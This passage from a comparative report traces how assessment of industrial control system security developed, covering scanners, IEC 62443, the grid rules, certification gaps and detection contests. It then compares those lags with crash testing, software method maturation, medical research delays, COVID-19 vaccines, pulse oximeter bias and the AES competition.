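Samanis, Gardiner and Rashid (2022), in *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools*, explain that an old controller's processor can be too slow to handle a burst of messages. The burst can also interrupt the steady stream of data that the machinery depends on. Duggan also points to careless programming. A controller may run for years on the few kinds of message it normally receives, then fail when a scanner sends a different kind and triggers a fault that was already there.

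Duggan's remedy was to get the same information without sending anything to the working system.

| What the tester wants to know | Usual method on an office network | Safer method in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines are present | Ping sweep | Read the records in network switches, follow the cables, or listen to existing traffic |
| Which services they offer | Try each port on each machine | Ask the machine itself through its own console, or scan a duplicate |
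| Which known flaws they have | Vulnerability scan | Look up the software version in a database of flaws, or scan a duplicate |

These methods take longer, and each can miss flaws. Looking up software versions finds only flaws that have been published. A duplicate system is expensive, and its settings may differ from the plant's in ways that matter.

Active scanning may have become safer. In *Clean Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator* (2024), the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested a commercial scanner, runZero, on a mock-up of a solar plant and its substation. The scans did not disturb the equipment and identified every device with an internet address, but they missed devices attached by serial cable, an older kind of connection. NREL cautioned that the result does not apply everywhere. A modern solar plant is an easier case than a refinery with thirty-year-old controllers.

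### Listening to the traffic

Passive monitoring is the alternative that attracted most investment. A monitor receives a copy of the traffic on the control network, decodes the messages and sends nothing. It can use the copy to list the devices, spot known attacks and warn of unusual behaviour.

Industrial traffic suits this method because it is repetitive. Lamberts and colleagues give the example of a tank whose inlet valve must close when the water reaches a maximum level. From records of normal operation, a program can learn a rule:

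`if the inlet valve is open, the water level is below the maximum`

An attacker who forces the valve open will eventually break the rule, whichever weakness they used. But the alarm may come late, because the tank is already too full when it sounds.

A passive monitor also cannot detect a device that sends no traffic, which is a serious limit where nobody has a reliable inventory. According to Samanis and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the devices in a typical plant do not use standard office protocols, and staff often list them by hand. They compared 28 free or trial tools for finding such devices and found nothing in the makers' documentation about the effects of running the tools on live equipment.

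Forescout's *A Founder's Perspective On The S4 ICS Detection Challenge* dates the foundations of one passive product to about 2009. Dedicated checks for weak controllers were on sale by January 2012, when Tenable (2012) released add-ons that let two of its scanners, one of them passive, identify insecure PLC settings.

### Standards and certificates

The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for automation engineers, formed the ISA99 committee in 2002 to write security standards (Cosman, *ISA99 Holds Virtual Plenary Meetings*). The committee's first standard appeared in 2007 (ISAGCA, *Status of the 62443 Standards*). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) joined the work, and the series became IEC 62443.

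| Part of IEC 62443 | Subject | First IEC edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Terms and concepts | 2009 |
| 2-1 | The owner's security programme | 2010 |
| 3-3 | Technical requirements for whole systems | 2013 |
| 2-4 | Requirements for service providers | 2015 |
| 4-1 | Secure product development | 2018 |
| 4-2 | Technical requirements for components | 2019 |
| 3-2 | Risk assessment | 2020 |

Assessors had no shared list of technical requirements for a control system until 2013, eleven years after the committee formed. The list for a single controller came six years later. Revisions have also been slow. ISA expected a new edition of part 2-1 in 2020 but did not announce its publication until January 2025 (ISA, 2025).

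NIST wrote a free guide to the same subject, SP 800-82. It circulated a draft in 2006 and published the first final edition in 2011. The current edition, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), also covers computers outside industrial control that affect the physical world. It gives advice on protecting a system but does not set a test with a pass mark.

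Certification began before the standards for components were ready. ISASecure, a programme run by an institute linked to ISA, issued its first certificates for controllers around 2011, using requirements the institute had written. The programme later based its requirements on IEC 62443. Manufacturers and large buyers both sit on the institute, and certification is voluntary unless a customer requires it.

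### Binding rules for the power grid

The North American grid got compulsory rules much earlier than most industries. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states, asked the industry for security standards in May 2002, according to a timeline in *Cyber Standards Final Rule* (Mix and Brenton, 2008). The industry's reliability body, NERC, adopted a voluntary standard on 13 August 2003.

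The next day a blackout cut off some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No attacker caused it, but it led Congress to make grid reliability standards compulsory. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave FERC the authority to approve these standards, including ones on computer security (FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security*). NERC submitted eight security standards in August 2006. FERC approved them in January 2008, and they took effect that April with a three-year phase-in (FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2008).

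The rules had to cover equipment that nobody could safely switch off, so FERC accepted NERC's proposal for "active" vulnerability assessments every three years instead of "live" ones, with a paper review in each year between. An active assessment can use a test system that represents the real one, and FERC also wanted owners to document how the two differed. The compromise was sensible, but it meant a utility could comply for years without anyone testing the controllers in use.

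The rules applied only to the bulk power system, which generates electricity and carries it over long distances. They did not cover waterworks or factories. Owners also drew up their own lists of critical assets, and FERC ordered NERC to add an outside review of those lists.

### Incidents beside the milestones

Five incidents dominate the public history of industrial attacks. In 2000 a former contractor in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used radio equipment to take over pumps and release hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage. In the Aurora test of March 2007, US government researchers wrecked a diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in June 2010, had damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges through their Siemens controllers. Attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and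 a second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv.

Work on most of the safeguards had started before the attacks that, judging by the dates, seem to have prompted them.

| Step | Year | Preceding incident | Was work already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA99 committee | 2002 | Maroochy, 2000 | No |
| First ISA99 standard | 2007 | Aurora, 2007 | Yes, since 2002 |
| Approval of the grid rules | 2008 | Aurora, 2007 | Yes, since 2002 |
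| NIST guide, first final edition | 2011 | Stuxnet, 2010 | Yes, since 2006 at the latest |
| First ISASecure certificates | about 2011 | Stuxnet, 2010 | Yes, the institute dates from 2007 |
| Tenable's checks for weak PLC settings | 2012 | Stuxnet, 2010 | Probably not |
| MITRE's catalogue of attacks | 2020 | Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Probably not |

Maroochy came two years before the committee, but the general alarm about infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also came before it, and we can't tell from the timing which of the two led to it. Aurora became public in September 2007, when CNN broadcast a video of the shaking generator. By then NERC had filed its rules and FERC had proposed to approve them, so the video may have hurried the final decision but cannot have started the process. The passive product that Forescout describes also predates Stuxnet, by a few months according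 to its founder.

Stuxnet had a clearer effect on research into controllers. It drew attention to Siemens equipment, and in 2011 the researcher Dillon Beresford showed several ways to attack a Siemens PLC. Others in the industry replied that singling out one manufacturer was unfair because all controllers had similar problems. Digital Bond's *PLC Security* presents the next project as a test of that claim.

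In January 2020, the non-profit research organisation MITRE released ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers have used against control systems. MITRE could not have compiled it until such attacks had happened. The catalogue took less than five years to develop, according to Dragos' *A Guide to Understanding the 2021 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations for ICS* (2021), so the work probably began around the time of the first Ukrainian blackout or later.

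### What testers found in the controllers

Digital Bond, an industrial security consultancy, called its test Project Basecamp. Six researchers, including Beresford, examined controllers and similar devices from several large manufacturers. They presented the results on 19 January 2012 without telling the manufacturers first (CISA's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*).

The devices did badly. Digital Bond reported hidden accounts, poorly protected passwords and ways to replace a controller's program. One device failed permanently early in the tests. Threatpost's *(Not) making the grade* reports that some controllers could not tolerate even a security scan. The worst performer, General Electric's D20, sold for around $15,000 and used hardware and built-in software more than two decades old.

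Digital Bond also released working attack code for the D20, hoping to shock manufacturers and owners into action. Owners could use the code to check their own devices, but attackers could use it too, and no repair existed yet. Because the sample was small and the team went looking for weak points, Basecamp could not show how common each flaw was, though it did support the claim that Siemens was not exceptional.

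Ten years later, a larger study by Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, found much the same in 45 families of industrial products from ten manufacturers. Every family had at least one trivial vulnerability, and the researchers reported 53 vulnerabilities in all. Of the devices whose update process they could examine, 78 per cent had no cryptographic signature on their built-in software, so an attacker could install an altered version. None of the systems they examined required a signature on the control program either.

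Two of the three researchers worked for Forescout, which sells monitoring for such networks, and they chose products that its customers used. Manufacturers were still disputing ten to fifteen findings at the end. But a second person checked each result, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) published advisories when Forescout first released the research.

The most important result for assessment is that 74 per cent of the product families had a security certificate. Wetzels and colleagues give several reasons why certification missed the flaws.

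Assessors often check that a security feature exists without trying to defeat it. Suppose an engineer's laptop requires a password before it will reprogram a controller. The assessor types a wrong password, the laptop rejects it, and the product passes. But if only the laptop checks the password, an attacker can send the command straight to the controller. To discover this, the assessor would have to work out the manufacturer's private protocol, which takes time that a certification budget may not cover. The manufacturer can also exclude that protocol from the agreed scope of the test.

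IEC 62443's security levels are also hard to apply because their definitions rest on phrases such as "moderate resources" and "sophisticated means". The levels run from protection against accidental misuse, at level 1, to protection against state-backed attackers, at level 4. Wetzels and colleagues imagine a teenager with a few weeks to spare, some free software and a basic grasp of Modbus, who could break many proprietary versions of the protocol. It is unclear whether this teenager would count as a level 3 or a level 4 attacker.

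The researchers found flaws that the standards cover. For some products, a certifier could fairly answer that level 1 certification does not require resistance to deliberate attack, but a buyer who sees a certificate is unlikely to assume that the product is certified only against accidents.

### Tests of the monitors

Evaluators can measure what a monitor misses by inserting attacks into recorded traffic, which puts no plant at risk. In January 2018, the organisers of S4, an industrial security conference, did this with traffic from an oil and gas company (Peterson, 2018, *Detect Cyber Attacks & Incidents*). Four products had to find 19 inserted attacks and incidents worth a total of 47 points. The competitors found less than half of them, and the best score for detecting them was 19 points, or 40 per cent.

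The three specialised products did well on attacks against widely used equipment, including most of those on Rockwell controllers, but much worse on rarer devices. Only one gave useful answers about the supervisory system that Peterson, one of the organisers, considered the most critical in the network. Peterson admitted that the scoring was flawed because it rewarded short answers as much as detailed ones. Better scoring would have changed the products' ranking more than it would have changed the list of attacks they missed.

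The organisers prepared a harder contest for 2019. A volunteer spent more than 400 hours working on 400 gigabytes of traffic from a mine, which covered about two hours of operation. About 25 vendors stayed away. Claroty, the previous winner, entered and then withdrew, fearing that competitors who sat out would exploit any weak result. Peterson (2019), in *Post Game Analysis S4 ICS Detection Challenge*, concluded that there would probably be no further contest. Buyers seldom ran such tests themselves, and real attacks rarely happened during a trial, so sales depended largely on marketing.

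In 2021, MITRE Engenuity, a foundation set up by MITRE, tested security products from five vendors, which paid to take part (Industrial Cyber's *MITRE Engenuity analyses five cybersecurity products for ability to handle Triton malware*). The testers imitated Triton, the malicious program used in a 2017 attack on the safety system of a Saudi refinery, and divided the attack into 100 steps. Dragos, one of the vendors, reports that its product recorded evidence of 93 steps and raised an informative alert for 63. The product missed a ping sweep because the test network had too few machines to set off the alarm.

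Microsoft also claimed success, reporting in a company blog post, *Microsoft scores highest in threat visibility coverage for MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* (pneray, 2021), that its product had visibility of 96 per cent of the steps. Visibility includes raw records that an analyst might never read, so the 63 alerts are closer to what an operator needs. Even that figure comes from a single attack on a small network, and the attack was four years old and already well studied.

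Academic results are plentiful but hard to compare. Lamberts and colleagues counted 130 new detection methods in 2021 alone. Across the 609 papers they reviewed, researchers tested each method on an average of 1.3 datasets, often private ones. A conference poster, *Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), compared four very different detectors on the same data and found that their performance varied with the type of attack. A single overall score can therefore hide that a detector nearly always misses one type of attack.

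Regulators began requiring network monitoring tools before there was good evidence that the tools find most of what they should, as happened with web scanners and the payment card rule. In June 2025 FERC approved a rule that makes utilities monitor the traffic inside their more important control networks. FERC had ordered the rule in January 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. FERC also gave NERC until September 2026 to submit a version that covers more equipment (NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*).

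### Whether low attack rates excused the delay

One reasonable defence of the slow progress is that owners were right to wait until tools were safer and the threat was clearer. Publicly known attacks that caused physical damage or cut off a service have been rare, with a handful in the two decades after 1999. Breakdowns and operator mistakes are everyday risks, and money spent on security testing is not available for dealing with them. Testing can also interrupt service, as it did for four hours when consultants tested the gas utility in Duggan's report.

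Industrial control equipment can stay in use for decades. A controller installed in 1995 with a 30-year life would have stayed in place until 2025, through the spread of Modbus TCP, Stuxnet and both Ukrainian blackouts. Its buyer needed an assessment that covered the threats of 2015, because by then the design could no longer be changed. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* similarly argues that a long period of complacency left the weaknesses more deeply entrenched as companies connected their plants.

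The low count is also uncertain. Dragos notes that many plants do not collect the evidence needed to reconstruct an attack and that intruders often explore quietly for a long time. Dragos sells monitoring products, so it has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound because a plant with no monitoring will mostly notice the attacks that break something. Isolation did not give full protection either. The Maroochy attacker needed only a radio, and Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks to computers with no internet connection.

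The defence is strongest for old, isolated plants, where a live test could do more harm than the attacks it might prevent. It is much weaker for new products, because a manufacturer can test a controller on a bench before selling it, without stopping a plant. Wetzels and colleagues were still finding trivial flaws in certified products more than ten years after Stuxnet.

### Dates and lags

The shared test method dates from 2013, when IEC 62443-3-3 gave assessors a common list of technical requirements, or from 2011 if the NIST guide is accepted instead. A step-by-step method for testing controllers followed in Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide for Cyber Assessment of Industrial Control Systems Field Devices* (2017). Required assessment is dated here from the end of the grid rules' phase-in. Counting from the day the rules took effect would shorten the lags for required assessment by three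 years.

Independent testing began with the 2018 contest, which measured how well monitors detect attacks, not how well scanners find flaws. The results from 2021 are too narrow to prove that the tools work, and the flaws in certified products suggest that the tools do not.

| Milestone | Year | Lag from first deployment (1979) | Lag from outside connection (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | 2012 at the latest (Tenable's PLC checks) | at most 33 years | at most 13 years |
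| Shared test method | 2013 (IEC 62443-3-3) | 34 years | 14 years |
| Required assessment | 2011 at the latest (North American grid rules) | at most 32 years | at most 12 years |
| Tools independently tested | 2018 at the latest (S4 contest) | at most 39 years | at most 19 years |
| Tools shown to work | not reached by 2026 | at least 47 years | at least 27 years |

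## Cars, medicine, software methods and cryptography

The five technologies covered so far all raise problems of computer security, where attackers adapt and software can change every week, which might make assessment unusually slow. Cars are a useful comparison because the physics of a collision stays the same from one model to the next, and few crashes involve someone trying to defeat the car's protection. Even so, good evidence that crash tests predict who survives appeared only about seventy years after cars came into mass use.

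### A century of car crashes

The dates here are for the United States. In 1896 the Duryea company built and sold thirteen cars, the first series made for sale in the country, and that year counts as first deployment. By 1925 the number of registered cars was well over half the number of households, which is a reasonable proxy for mass use even though some families owned two.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the first car safety measures dealt with drivers, through education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Deaths kept rising, and attention moved to seat belts and to a car's "crashworthiness", which made manufacturers responsible too.

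Research on surviving crashes had started long before that change. General Motors crash-tested a car against a barrier in 1934. In 1942 the engineer Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. They lived because what they landed on spread the force over more of the body and a longer time, which suggested that designers could make car interiors do the same.

Manufacturers were free to ignore such findings until Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. Most of the first federal standards took effect in January 1968. One allowed the steering column to move no more than five inches towards the driver when the car hit a barrier at 30 miles an hour. Manufacturers certified their own cars, and the government bought some to check.

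A pass told buyers nothing about which car was safer. In 1979 the federal safety agency, NHTSA, began to publish results for individual models from crashes at 35 miles an hour, which involve 36 per cent more energy than crashes at 30. A dummy in the driver's seat carries sensors, and engineers convert the readings from its head into a number called the Head Injury Criterion:

HIC = T × a^2.5

Here a is the head's average deceleration over T seconds, in multiples of gravity. Engineers use the period that gives the highest score. An average of 60 times gravity for 0.036 seconds scores about 1,000, which was the US limit for many years. At 50 times gravity for the same period, the score is about 640, so reducing the deceleration by a sixth cuts the score by more than a third.

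The formula came from laboratory experiments, and the test used one speed and a flat barrier, so cars with good scores might have done no better on the road. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, checked this by studying head-on collisions between cars with good scores and cars with poor ones. Both drivers were in the same collision, so differences in driving speed or road conditions largely cancelled out. In 1994 he reported that when the two cars weighed the same, belted drivers of the better-scoring cars had a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of dying. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found a similar pattern in Sweden in 2002. Judged by serious and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars in the European rating scheme were about 30 per cent safer than cars with fewer stars or no rating, though the stars did not predict minor injuries.

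Kahane worked for the agency that published the American ratings, and Tingvall was a leading figure in the European scheme, so neither check was fully independent. But both used police records of real crashes, and it is harder for carmakers to tune a car to real crashes than to a laboratory test. There is no equivalent record for the security tools in earlier sections, because many break-ins go unnoticed and few owners publish the details.

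Good scores still reflected safety only in the kinds of crash that the tests imitated. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits the barrier. The institute first tested eleven models from the more expensive end of the market, and only three did acceptably.

Weidinger and colleagues also cite estimates of the lives saved. The campaigner Ralph Nader credited safety engineering programmes with saving more than 150,000 lives by 1985, and NHTSA put the total from 1960 to 2012 at 613,501. NHTSA's figure does not measure what testing achieved, because it begins six years before the Act and more than half of it comes from seat belts, which save lives only if people wear them.

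| Milestone | Year | Lag from first deployment (1896) | Lag from mass use (1925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | 1934 (General Motors barrier test) | 38 years | 9 years |
| Shared test method | 1968 (federal standards) | 72 years | 43 years |
| Required assessment | 1968 (federal standards) | 72 years | 43 years |
| Tools tested and shown to work | 1994 (Kahane's comparison) | 98 years | 69 years |

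The milestones for cars are coded more loosely than those for software. General Motors used its crash barrier only in-house, and nobody plants faults in a car to count how many a crash test finds, so the comparison with road deaths stands in for the last two milestones. The order is still familiar, with an early tool leading to a binding rule only after decades and proof that the test worked coming later still. The longest gap between two milestones ran from 1934 to 1968, although engineers already knew how to run a barrier crash test.

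### From an idea to a usable software method

An assessment tool is itself a technology that somebody has to invent, develop and persuade others to use. Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*, measured how long software technologies such as structured programming, compiler construction and the Unix operating system took to get from the first idea to readiness for wide use. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest 23. The mean was 17 years, including 7.5 years to get from a working technology to wide availability. An earlier paper, Riddle's *The magic number eighteen plus or minus three* (1984), has a similar figure in its title.

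*Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) describes the six phases that Redwine and Riddle used and the event that ends each one.

| Phase | What ends it |
|---|---|
| Basic research | Someone states the problem clearly or finds a key idea |
| Concept formulation | A paper or demonstration presents a clear solution |
| Development and extension | A usable version becomes available |
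| Internal enhancement | People outside the development group start to use it |
| External enhancement | Users gather substantial evidence that it is valuable |
| Popularisation | Milestones at 40 and 70 per cent of the relevant users |

The averages are less reliable than they look. Locklear starts the 23-year case at basic research, while Pfleeger (1998) starts it one phase later, at concept formulation. Locklear gives the number of technologies as 17 in one place and 14 in another, and Pfleeger's *Making change* (1998) lists 17. Of the 14 whose progress Locklear reports, only six had reached the last phase by 1985. Two, including software metrics, were still in the third phase. The 17-year mean can therefore rest on at most six finished cases, unless Redwine and Riddle estimated the others. Leaving out the unfinished cases would make the typical wait look too short.

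Redwine and Riddle's figures also start with the idea for a method, whereas an assessment lag starts with the sale or spread of the technology that needs checking. If the method already exists, most of the early phases are unnecessary. Taint tracking was already in use on desktop computers when researchers adapted it for phones, and container scanners could draw on existing databases of flaws. The 7.5 years from a working technology to wide availability are a closer match to an assessment lag. Web scanners, for example, were on sale by 2002, and the card industry's rule on web applications became binding in 2008.

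Locklear reports that Redwine and Riddle found that a technology did not spread without a recognised need, training, committed managers and reports of good experience elsewhere. High costs and awkward purchasing rules slowed its spread. Adoption could be almost immediate where a need was already pressing, but they thought deliberate efforts could speed up the whole process only to a limited degree.

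Reports of experience were often hard to interpret. In *Making change*, Pfleeger cites a group of 1980s studies that compared a newer kind of programming language with COBOL, then the standard language of business. Development with the newer kind ranged from 15 per cent faster to 90 per cent slower, so a manager who read all of the studies would have had good reason to wait before adopting it.

Redwine and Riddle also warned that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from the timelines of others. This is a fair objection to forecasting a single year, but a weaker one to forecasting a range, because their own cases, though varied, all took more than a decade.

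### Why four figures of 17 years do not agree

People who work on health policy often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Redwine and Riddle's mean is also 17 years, but this match is weak evidence that new methods of any kind need about that long.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for the origin of the 17-year figure for medicine. They found 23 papers that measured delays in health research, but few were comparable. Some measured from ethical approval to publication, some from publication to a clinical guideline, and others from a chemical's first synthesis to regulatory approval. Only one followed research all the way into practice.

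Three of the reviewed works reported a lag of 17 years. Balas and Boren studied a range of treatments, Grant and colleagues studied the care of newborn babies, and Wratschko wrote about the drug industry.

| Work | Start | End | What the 17 years represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren (2000) | Original research | Use in practice | A sum of averages from separate studies |
| Grant and colleagues (2003) | The oldest of four generations of cited papers | The most recent paper | The middle of a range from 13 to 21 |
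| Wratschko (2009) | Discovery of a drug | Sale of the drug | The top of a range whose average was 12 |

These works measured different periods, so their matching results don't support each other. Suppose a drug takes 17 years from discovery to sale and doctors then take another 5 years to adopt it. The time from research to practice is 22 years, so a work that reports 17 years for that whole period contradicts one that reports 17 years from discovery to sale.

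Another weakness of Balas and Boren's 17-year total is that it adds up averages for successive stages, which hides the spread and carries any error in one stage into the total. One of the studies they used gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage. Morris and colleagues calculated that allowing for this range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

One study in the review found that drugs took 11 to 67 years, and 28 on average, to get from the enabling scientific research to the market. Another found that doctors had widely used lidocaine as a preventive treatment after heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Web scanners also came into use ahead of the evidence.

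Morris and colleagues suggest that the estimates converge partly because very long delays are the hardest to trace. Records and memories become patchier further back in time, and citation indexes cover only certain years, which limits how high the averages can be. If that is right, some of the agreement comes from the sources researchers search rather than from medicine itself.

The exact length of the delay matters to people who pay for research. One analysis of British spending on heart disease research estimated that the health gains were worth a return of 9 per cent a year with a delay of 17 years, 13 per cent with a delay of 10 years, and 6 per cent with a delay of 25 years. But Morris and colleagues do not treat every delay as waste, because some of the time goes on finding out whether a treatment is safe.

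### How COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

Vaccines are the clearest case of people shortening a long delay. In *Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines*, Mao, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) compared ten COVID-19 vaccines with eight others. The median time from the idea for a vaccine to its first approval by a regulator in a low- or middle-income country was 0.90 years for the COVID-19 vaccines and 14.16 years for the others. Those others ranged from 4 years for a polio vaccine to 34 years for a Japanese encephalitis vaccine.

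In June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had been approved, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues explained in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* how one might be developed quickly. They drew on their earlier case studies of medical delays, which had identified four ways to save time: spend more, run stages in parallel, start a stage before the previous one has removed the risk, and improve procedures such as ethics review.

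| Stage | Usual practice | What changed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Finish them before human trials | Inovio continued them during its first human trial, and Moderna at first skipped one stage |
| Human trials | Wait for the results of each phase before starting the next | Oxford's Jenner Institute planned a combined second and third phase with British regulators |
| Regulatory review | Begin when the application is complete | Regulators followed the trials while they were running |
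| Manufacturing | Expand once the vaccine has succeeded | Developers began to add capacity before they had results |

Much of the usual delay is time spent waiting for a grant, an ethics committee or a company's decision to pay for a larger trial. COVID-19 vaccines got priority at every step. The Australian laboratory that ran animal trials for two of the vaccine teams said that reaching that stage normally took one to two years but had taken a couple of months this time.

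Running stages in parallel costs more because some of the work is wasted. A company that builds a factory before the trial results arrive loses the money if the vaccine fails, as about 90 per cent of candidates do. Governments and charities took over much of that risk. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that the US government alone spent $18 billion to $23 billion developing the vaccines.

The large trials still took place. These trials produce a result only when enough participants have caught the disease for researchers to compare the vaccinated group with the others. Developers chose trial sites by tracking infection rates around the world, and infections were plentiful during the pandemic. If the disease had been rare, developers would have had to wait for enough cases, however much money they spent.

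Earlier work also explains part of the speed. The Jenner Institute and Inovio had both been developing vaccines against MERS, a disease caused by a related virus. The Jenner team already had a platform, a harmless carrier virus into which it could insert material from a new disease. The team could also show regulators safety data from similar vaccines. Hanney and colleagues treat such platforms as a fifth way to save time.

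The start date therefore matters as much here as it does for websites. The *Rapid development map for the ChAdOx1 nCoV vaccine (AZD 1222)* dates the emergency approval of the Oxford vaccine to 30 December 2020, day 349 of the project. It also credits years of earlier research, including investment by the UK Vaccine Network, established in 2015. Counting from that year would make the lag about five years instead of one. Mao and colleagues' comparison also depends on the choice of start date, and they picked the eight older vaccines as illustrations, not as a random sample. Neither problem could explain a sixteenfold difference, but the typical figure for vaccines could easily be several years above or below 14.

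Hanney and colleagues doubted that other fields could copy all of this. Lockdowns had closed many other laboratories, so concentrating on one disease displaced less research than it normally would. It seems easier to reuse better procedures and ready-made platforms than to recreate the conditions of a worldwide emergency.

### A test accepted too early

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less red light, so the device compares the two signals and looks up the matching oxygen level in a stored table. Manufacturers built these tables by taking blood samples from healthy volunteers who breathed air with less and less oxygen.

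Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters mostly on volunteers with light skin. Skin pigment affects the light the device measures, so on darker skin it can show a normal reading when the oxygen level is dangerously low. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that this happened to Black patients at nearly three times the rate for white patients. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that hospitals had by then used the device for decades and that Bickler and colleagues had documented the effect in 2005.

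The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a warning in February 2021, sixteen years after that paper and more than thirty years after oximeters became routine in operating theatres. Its 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to include at least two dark-skinned volunteers, or 15 per cent of the group, whichever was larger. Two people are too few to measure an error that varies from person to person. In January 2025 the agency proposed tests with at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones.

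The oximeter would have looked mature in the 1980s by the milestones used for software, because it had a test method, published accuracy figures and a regulator's clearance. The accuracy figures were correct for the people in the sample, but doctors applied them to everyone. The same regulator made a similar mistake with medicines from 1977 to 1993, when it kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so doctors chose doses for women from data that came mostly from men.

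Gaikwad argues that in cases like these the remedy came from evaluators outside the original community, not from better versions of the existing tests. The history of the oximeter supports only part of that. Bickler and colleagues specialized in measuring blood oxygen and found the error with their field's ordinary methods. Nobody with the power to change the rules acted on it until a prominent journal published figures from hospital patients during a pandemic, when oximeters had become a household item. Outside evaluators can find faults that insiders have missed, but it may still take years for anyone to fix a fault after it is published.

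### A cipher tested before anyone used it

In one case from cryptography, assessment came first. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. DES, the US government's standard cipher since 1977, had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. In July 1998 a machine that cost a civil liberties group about $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. Many cryptographers had also distrusted DES from the start because its designers, who had consulted the National Security Agency, kept their reasons for the design secret.

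NIST chose the replacement in public.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | NIST announces the plan for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) |
| August 1998 | It publishes 15 candidate ciphers from teams around the world |
| August 1999 | It narrows the field to five |
| October 2000 | It selects Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen |
| November 2001 | It publishes the standard |

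Anyone could attack the candidates, and the teams had a strong incentive to break one another's. Cryptographers found a serious weakness in one, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. Others lost support over the following year because of published attacks or slow performance. These failures harmed nobody, since no bank or government depended on the losing designs. Public analysis began about three years before the standard came out, so the assessment lag was negative.

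Several conditions made this possible. A cipher is small and exactly specified, so analysts in different countries can study the same object. Cryptographers also shared a strict definition of failure, which was any attack that works faster than trying every key. Buyers could strengthen the old standard by applying it three times, so they could wait nearly five years for a replacement. And NIST could motivate entrants because the US government and much of industry would adopt the winner.

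The winning cipher held up well against the kind of attack the competition had examined. Ten years after the standard appeared, the best published attack on the full cipher with its shortest key was only about four times faster than trying every key, which made no practical difference.

When NIST chose Rijndael as AES, it missed a weakness in the programs that ran the cipher. Rijndael looks up values in tables, and NIST had classed table lookups as safe from timing attacks, which work out a key from how long a computer takes to use it. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered a complete AES key from a server with a timing attack. Recently used table entries load faster than others, so the delays depended on the key. Programmers and chip makers could prevent this without changing the cipher, but NIST had not warned them that they needed to.

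Gaikwad describes an older version of the same gap. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that criminals had exploited faulty programs, poor installation and careless staff, and had almost never broken the banks' ciphers mathematically. Cryptographers had spent two decades testing the ciphers, the part of the system that caused the fewest losses. The AES competition shows that a demanding buyer can have a component assessed before it goes into use, but the systems built around it still need their own assessments.

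### How strict testing regimes arose

In most fields, assessment did not begin with a competition. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) summarises case studies that the company commissioned from outside experts in December 2024. They cover civil aviation, cybersecurity, banking, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals require strict tests before a product goes into use, and these requirements often arose after well-documented failures.

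American drug law fits that pattern. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and a year later Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. The second major step followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how the paediatric cardiologist Helen Taussig brought the drug's effects to Senator Estes Kefauver's attention. She was convinced that the American system would have approved it for widespread use. In October 1962 Congress passed a law that also required evidence that a drug works.

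Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry before the thalidomide scandal reached the United States. The disaster won the votes for a reform already being prepared, much as the 2003 blackout did for the North American grid rules. Benamouzig and Carpenter's *The History and Evolution of Testing in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, one of the eight case studies, attributes change partly to disasters, but also to scientific advances and to public and commercial demand for information about medicines.

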